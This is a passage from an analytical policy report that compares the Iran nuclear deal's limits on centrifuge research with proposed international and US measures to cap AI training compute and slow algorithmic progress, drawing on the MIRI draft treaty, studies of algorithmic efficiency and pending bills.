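The timing gives the defenders a stronger argument. Iran complied with the research restrictions until September 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Third Nuclear Breach*, and began learning to run the IR-6 in large cascades only afterwards. The Arms Control Association (2022) judged that most of Iran's breaches could be reversed, probably within three months given the political will, but that the knowledge Iran had gained from several of them could not. Davenport (2024), in *Constraining Iran’s Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA*, wrote that the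 expansion since 2019 had "irreversibly altered" the routes open to Iran if it chose to build a weapon. CSIS identified the production of uranium enriched to 60 percent and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as the two steps that taught Iran the most.

The deal's critics largely agree on this point. JINSA wrote in 2022 that developing and operating advanced machines had given Iran "invaluable, irreversible know-how" that it lacked when the deal took effect. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances* likewise ties Iran's new knowledge and experience to its violations of the deal. JINSA saw this know-how as a reason not to return to the 2015 terms, since Iran would keep it even with the machines in storage and, by JINSA's estimate, would have a breakout time of only 6.5 months.

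If Iran learned important things by breaking the limits, then the limits had been keeping it from learning them. That would mean the limits slowed research, but it would not contradict the Institute's "did not slow" finding, which concerns Iran's ability to build centrifuges quickly. A country can keep that ability and still know less about running the machines.

The deal's defenders leave out what Iran learned between 2016 and 2019, when it ran small IR-6 cascades, found that its carbon-fibre bellows failed, fed uranium into the IR-8 for the first time and, according to Salehi, wrote most of its design software. That knowledge is just as irreversible, and the deal permitted nearly all of the work that produced it.

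### Materials, sabotage and hidden machines

Several other things affected Iran's centrifuges in the same years, most importantly materials. *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* (Burkhard and Albright, 2022) reported that Iran had made no IR-2ms in years, and that observers suspected a shortage of maraging steel for the bellows. High-grade maraging steel is hard to make, and it was unclear whether Iran had learned to make it or found a foreign supplier. If steel was the bottleneck, Iran would have built few new IR-2ms between 2016 and 2019 even if the deal had allowed them.

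Albright and Burkhard could not tell whether the IR-6's poor reliability came from its design or from a lack of good components. Only a design fault would suggest too little testing. Iran might have lacked good components because of sanctions and export controls, or because workshops had to improvise after the sabotage of 2020 and 2021. The sabotage came after Iran had dropped the limits, so it does not explain any slow progress before 2019, but it makes the following years a poor guide to what an undisturbed programme could have achieved.

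Hidden machines would distort the evidence in the opposite direction. Between September and November 2022, Iran installed 1,566 IR-2ms in nine cascades, although it had supposedly been unable to make them. Albright and colleagues could not determine where they came from. Iran might have built them since 2018, or it might have made them before 2016 and kept them undeclared. The second possibility would fit an old suspicion that Iran had produced about 3,000 IR-2ms for the main plant and installed only 1,000. If they were made before 2016, new production contributed less to the 2022 build-up than it appeared to, and the inspectors' counts during the lull never included all of Iran's machines.

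Secret research would matter more for quality. The Institute suspected that Iran had sped up development by May 2018 at the latest, and the allegations about tests at Kalaye Electric were never publicly resolved. If Iran secretly ran mechanical tests on more than the permitted two machines of each model, its progress by 2019 reflects weak enforcement as well as the rules. But to replace the experience it was missing, Iran would have needed a hidden cascade of advanced centrifuges running on uranium, and there is no public evidence of one.

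### What no one can compare

The limits applied for three years and eight months of their intended ten years, and the IR-6 never got past the first stage of its timetable in that period. The limits would have held Iran back the most between 2020 and 2026, when a programme moving at the pace of the IR-2m or IR-4 would have been running full IR-6 cascades while the deal still allowed no more than 20 or 30 machines. The early years are therefore not enough to show whether a decade of limits would have worked, and the fast build-up after 2019 is not evidence that it would have failed.

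It is also unclear what would have happened in Iran without the deal. Sanctions would probably have stayed in place or tightened, carbon fibre and steel would have been harder to buy, and sabotage or air strikes might have come sooner. Iran could have been free to run as many IR-6s as it liked and still lacked the parts to build them. Defenders of the deal tend to overlook these pressures and imagine Iran testing freely. Alternatively, the parties might have kept extending the interim agreement, which already restricted Iran's advanced cascades, and then the deal's own limits would have made little difference.

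The delay of two to four and a half years in reaching a large IR-6 cascade therefore measures how far Iran fell behind its own earlier pace. The interim agreement caused part of the delay and the bellows may have caused part, but public information doesn't show how much. Lost output is even harder to quantify, because that would require measurements from an IR-6 cascade built without hurry, from good parts, after several years of large-scale tests, and Iran never had one.

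## Limiting chip and algorithm improvement under a compute cap

Since 2023, several groups have proposed capping the computing power used to train an AI model. Such a cap becomes less effective as each unit of computing achieves more, just as a limit on the number of centrifuges does when each centrifuge enriches more uranium. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, took some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues combined a cap with limits on research, much as the Iran deal limited both the number of centrifuges and research on better ones. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent AI much smarter than humans until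 it can be built safely.

### How a fixed cap loses force

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The finished model's capability depends on that number and on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. If efficiency triples every year and a treaty caps each run at 10^25 operations, then after three years a run at the cap will produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 27 (3 × 3 × 3) times as many operations at the start. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to 1/27 of its original level, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations.

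Better chips weaken a cap on the number of chips, but not a cap on operations, which a faster chip only reaches sooner. Similarly, a limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have done little to restrict enrichment if Iran could have used IR-2ms for all of them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting hardware in "H100-equivalents", the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, much as a centrifuge limit could be written in SWU, the unit of enrichment work.

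Better chips still make a forbidden run cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a rise in computing per dollar of about 1.3 times a year, or 2.2 times in three years. Scher and colleagues point out that more efficient chips also use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Critics of the Iran deal worried about small secret plants for a similar reason.

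Better algorithms have no close counterpart in enrichment. Physics sets the amount of separative work needed to turn natural uranium into a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium at about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). A limit in SWU would therefore have stayed equally strict however good Iran's centrifuges became. Nobody knows of a similar fixed amount of computing for a given AI capability, and the amount that developers need keeps falling. A cap on computing operations has to fall with it, or something else has to slow the improvement of algorithms.

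### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett uses a rate of about threefold a year, as do Scher and colleagues. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could trace only a 3,360-fold gain to particular inventions, or 2.1 times a year. They quote the older estimate as 2.83 times a year, but a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year, which is closer to their own figure.

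| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Worth of a capped run after three years | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Rate used by Barnett and by Scher and colleagues | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 2.5 times | 22,000 times over eleven years | 16 times | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The choice of rate changes the cap after three years by almost a factor of three, and the true rate under a cap may well lie outside this range. The historical rates come from a period when the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements helped more in larger runs. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, part of the measured progress would stop too. On the other hand, their figures leave out inventions made after 2023 and reasoning models, which work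 through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, though these models need more computing each time someone uses them.

### The deal's rules applied to AI

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system through a technical body.

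Scher and colleagues make many comparisons with arms control. They liken chip monitoring to IAEA safeguards, borrow the term "breakout", and compare their cap with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which hindered the development of larger warheads by limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparisons with Iran's centrifuge rules in the table and the paragraphs after it are this report's own inferences from the two texts, unless a source is named for the comparison.

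| Rule in the Iran deal | Possible counterpart in AI | Nearest rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of centrifuge models | List of approved chip designs or training methods | List of approved methods for runs above 10^22 operations |
| Small test cascades | Ceiling on experimental compute | Unlisted methods only in runs below 10^22 |
| Recombined output | Deleting experimental models | The coalition can ask for copies of models from monitored runs |
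| Approval before a prototype | Approval before a training run | Written approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 |
| Inventory of rotor tubes and bellows | Tracking of chips from the factory onward | Monitored production and a register updated every 90 days |
| New measurement every eight months | Regular resetting of the cap | Changes whenever the technical body thinks them necessary |

Inspectors could probably enforce a closed list of approved chip designs, because AI chips have recognisable features, such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory. The list would restrict progress only if it left out designs that had not yet been built. The Iran deal's list of permitted centrifuges included the barely developed IR-8, which left Iran plenty to work on. A chip list that included every announced design would likewise leave manufacturers plenty to work on.

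The MIRI draft applies its list to training methods instead. Inspectors would read the code of each run above 10^22 operations and check that it used only approved techniques. This would be harder than measuring a rotor because a developer can write the same technique in many ways, but the inspectors would have the complete code.

**Experimental compute.** A cap on the computing researchers can use to try out new methods would be similar to limiting Iran to small test cascades. Barnett describes two versions. One would limit the operations a researcher or company could use in a given period, for example to 10^21 a month. The other would limit the hardware they could own, for example to five H100s. The hardware limit is closer to the Iran deal, which restricted the number of machines under test but not how long Iran could run them.

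The MIRI draft's list of approved methods has a similar effect. Only those methods are allowed above 10^22 operations, so a developer could try a new method only in runs up to 1 percent of the size of the largest legal run. By comparison, Iran's cascade of ten IR-6s was about 6 percent of the size of a production cascade. But the draft's threshold applies to each run separately, while the deal limited the total number of machines of each model. A developer could therefore do a hundred small experiments without approval, together using as much computing as the largest legal run. The draft relies on a separate ban on the research itself to prevent this.

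**Recombined output.** Iran had to mix its test streams back together so that experiments did not add to its uranium stock. A similar rule could require an AI company to delete every experimental model after measuring it. This would keep the company from selling experiments as products, but it would be much harder to check, because inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, while someone can copy a model file before deleting the original. As in Iran, the researchers would also keep what they had learned.

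Stocks matter in AI as well. Partly enriched uranium gave Iran a head start, and an existing model gives a developer the same kind of head start, because improving it takes much less computing than training a new one. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. The MIRI draft therefore sets a lower cap, 10^23 operations, on further training of existing models.

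**Approval before prototypes.** Iran could design centrifuges freely on a computer but needed permission to build one. AI research does not clearly separate design from prototype, because researchers test an idea by training a model with it. The MIRI draft would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations. The developer would hand over all its training code and data before the run, and inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing.

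**Inventories.** Tracking chips may be easier than tracking rotors was. Iran made rotors in its own workshops, while the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Under the draft, monitoring would start at the factory and follow each chip to a declared data centre. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's experience of checking parts and materials across a supply chain.

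The draft would also let its governing council limit the number of chips produced each year, so that no country could build up a surplus, leave the agreement and quickly train a banned model. The deal's limit of 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year had a similar purpose. Equipment made before the inventory began is the weak point in both cases. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but say that finding those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult, and the draft's threshold is 16 chips.

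Every eight months, the long-term plan's equivalence rule would have used a new measurement to adjust the number of centrifuges Iran could install. An AI version of the rule would divide the original compute cap by the gain in efficiency since the cap began. If efficiency tripled every year, each eight-month reset would cut the cap to 48 percent of its previous level. If efficiency grew 2.1 times a year, each reset would cut the cap to 61 percent.

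The MIRI draft has no such formula. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council. If they disagreed, the old cap would return and become looser every month. A formula agreed in advance would avoid that.

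A formula would be hard to apply because algorithmic efficiency has no agreed unit, whereas inspectors can work out a cascade's output from three hours of weighing and sampling. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with a design from before 2017 and not at all when compared with a more recent one. A treaty would therefore have to name the reference model and the test. Developers would then have a reason to keep their best methods out of the test, just as Iran would have had a reason to declare a low rotor speed.

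### Whether small experiments are enough

A cap on experimental compute would achieve little if researchers could learn most of what they need from small runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that more compute lets researchers run more experiments. Two studies from 2025 give some evidence on how much compute they need.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations that developers had used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware used. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under caps of different sizes.

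About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even under a strict cap, whether it was set at the amount of computing used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or at eight H100s. Nine of them needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments behind ZeRO, a method for splitting a large model across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have blocked them even though a cap on operations would not.

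Barnett concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". He cautions that the papers describe successful experiments and leave out failed ones, so the true use of computing was higher. He also did not count later work, which was often needed to confirm that an idea still helped in larger models. Companies that keep their methods secret may need more computing than the ones he studied. But researchers with less computing would use it more carefully, which would make a cap less effective than his counts suggest.

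The computing used to develop each innovation was also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, so caps at those levels might begin to slow progress. It is unclear how much of this growth was necessary, since researchers at large companies had more computing every year and little reason to use it sparingly.

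The count's main weakness is that it treats all innovations as equal. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. They then measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, including the change to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 in total. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

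They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they put the gain from switching designs at 352 times. A second change, to a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data, added 3.7 times. These two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, made up 88 percent of the gains they could explain. (They calculated the share in logarithms, because the gains multiply.)

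The extrapolation is long. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and they fitted their curves to runs that started at 10^16 operations, about a millionth of a 2023 budget. They also did no experiments on training data. Few researchers have tried to optimize large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The figure of 352 is therefore much less certain than the finding that the Transformer's lead grew with size.

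Barnett measured how much computing it took to introduce an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the idea was worth at different scales. This difference helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about caps, since Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing "may substantially slow" progress in algorithms. The Transformer illustrates both findings. The 2017 paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. By the MIRI draft's estimate of their speed, 16 H100s could do the same work in about 42 minutes. A cap at 10^22 operations would not have prevented the invention. The Transformer's lead was already visible in small runs, but nobody could have learned from those runs alone how valuable it would become.

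The discovery of a better balance between model size and training data is stronger evidence that a compute cap would slow algorithm improvement. An influential 2020 paper had recommended making models too large for the amount of data they learned from, partly because its evidence came from small models. Researchers corrected this by studying larger ones. Iran's IR-6 centrifuge similarly performed well in small cascades but poorly in full ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might look worse than existing ones in small training runs but better in large ones, so researchers under a cap might discard them.

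*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that progress has favoured large scales and models a case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Even if AI systems took over AI research and produced much better algorithms, capability could then rise no further without more compute. If the real world worked this way, a compute cap would by itself limit the gains from better algorithms, and it would need fewer cuts than the threefold rate implies. But the paper presents this case as an extreme, and Gundlach and colleagues also found some improvements that help about as much in small training runs as in large ones.

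If a fixed cap bars anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, researchers also do not need to know which methods would work best at 10^26. They would lack the evidence they need only if they had to test new methods at scales well below those developers could use. The Iran deal created such a gap between test cascades and production cascades, and the MIRI draft would create one between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

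### Proposals to limit research and pace

The MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of work directly, rather than rely on a ceiling on experiments: ways to make general-purpose AI more capable or its training much more efficient, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning monitored, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, which goes well beyond anything in the Iran deal.

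Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, steady progress would shrink the amount of computing that inspectors have to watch, each year leaving a third of the previous year's amount. Second, progress can come in jumps with little warning. They cite a 2024 study for the estimate that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of normal progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a 60-fold gain, which suggests that the size of even past gains is unsettled. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that no cap would restrain it.

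Nothing like this draft is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. In the United States, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers three Senate proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. Senators expected none of them to advance.

A House proposal from late 2026 comes closer to regulating improvement itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, and did not mention limits on pace.

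The discussion draft would let CAISI, an AI standards centre in the Commerce Department, require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to the development of their most advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of progress and with AI that improves AI. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which they think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

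A bound on inputs could cap experimental compute, and CAISI could check it by measuring how much computing a company used. A bound on capabilities would be closer to what the bill's sponsors want to control, but someone would have to decide how to measure a model's capability and what to do if a model was more capable after training than expected. Under the quoted wording, developers would specify the bounds and then have to keep to them, much as Iran submitted its own long-term plan and then had to follow it. The plan worked as a limit only because the six powers had negotiated its contents, and the bill's bounds would similarly depend on how hard CAISI pushed for strict ones.

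Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the end of the delay could match one that used about five times as much compute at the start. If efficiency rose 2.1-fold each year, it could match one that used about three times as much.

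Two rival bills would restrict improvement less directly. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would limit what the public can use more than what researchers can learn. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December 2026.

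### Objections to limiting research

**Algorithms spread easily.** Unlike a centrifuge rotor, which helps only the workshop that made it, a published method can reach every AI company within days. By Barnett's count, 12 of the 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek. If one researcher leaked a much more efficient method, every cap based on the old methods would become too loose at once.

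Scher and colleagues reply that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. They cite American laws that make some nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it and let agencies block the publication of certain patents. They would first restrict publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such rules could slow the spread of new methods but could not withdraw those already known. There is also evidence that some methods help mainly in large runs, so a leaked method of that kind would be less useful to someone with only a few chips.

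**Research is hard to see.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people may be critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors might also find an unapproved method in the code of a monitored run, which would be evidence of banned research.

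These measures would work better against large projects than small ones. The draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. It also allows 16 unmonitored H100s, twice the hardware cap under which about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible. Lowering the allowance would not help much, because smaller groups of chips are harder to find.

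Counting researchers also becomes less useful if AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues judged that models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which would be much more invasive. By December 2026, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were drafting rules for automated AI research.

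**Openness and useful work would suffer.** A ban on publishing would end much of the open exchange that AI research depends on, and tracking scientists' employment would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that without an agreement, AI could concentrate power even more, and that narrowly defined powers, multilateral controls and transparency could limit abuse.

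They also argue that unrestricted research would eventually require more surveillance. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If efficiency rose threefold a year, after three years that threshold would have to fall to 0.6 H100-equivalents, less than a single chip, to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might not be possible. This argument is strong if the threefold rate applies to small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at 10^16 operations may have risen only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the threshold would still be 6.5 H100-equivalents after three years.

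The draft exempts AI for specific purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, if it does not advance general capabilities. This boundary would be hard to police because a faster way to train a drug-discovery model may also work for a general one. The draft would restrict methods that "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, and would leave an international office to interpret those words. In the Iran deal, the words "roughly" and "consistent" caused disputes even though inspectors could count the centrifuges. A numerical test, such as a limit on the computing saved at a stated scale, would be clearer, but someone would have to run the forbidden experiment to find out whether a method exceeded the limit.
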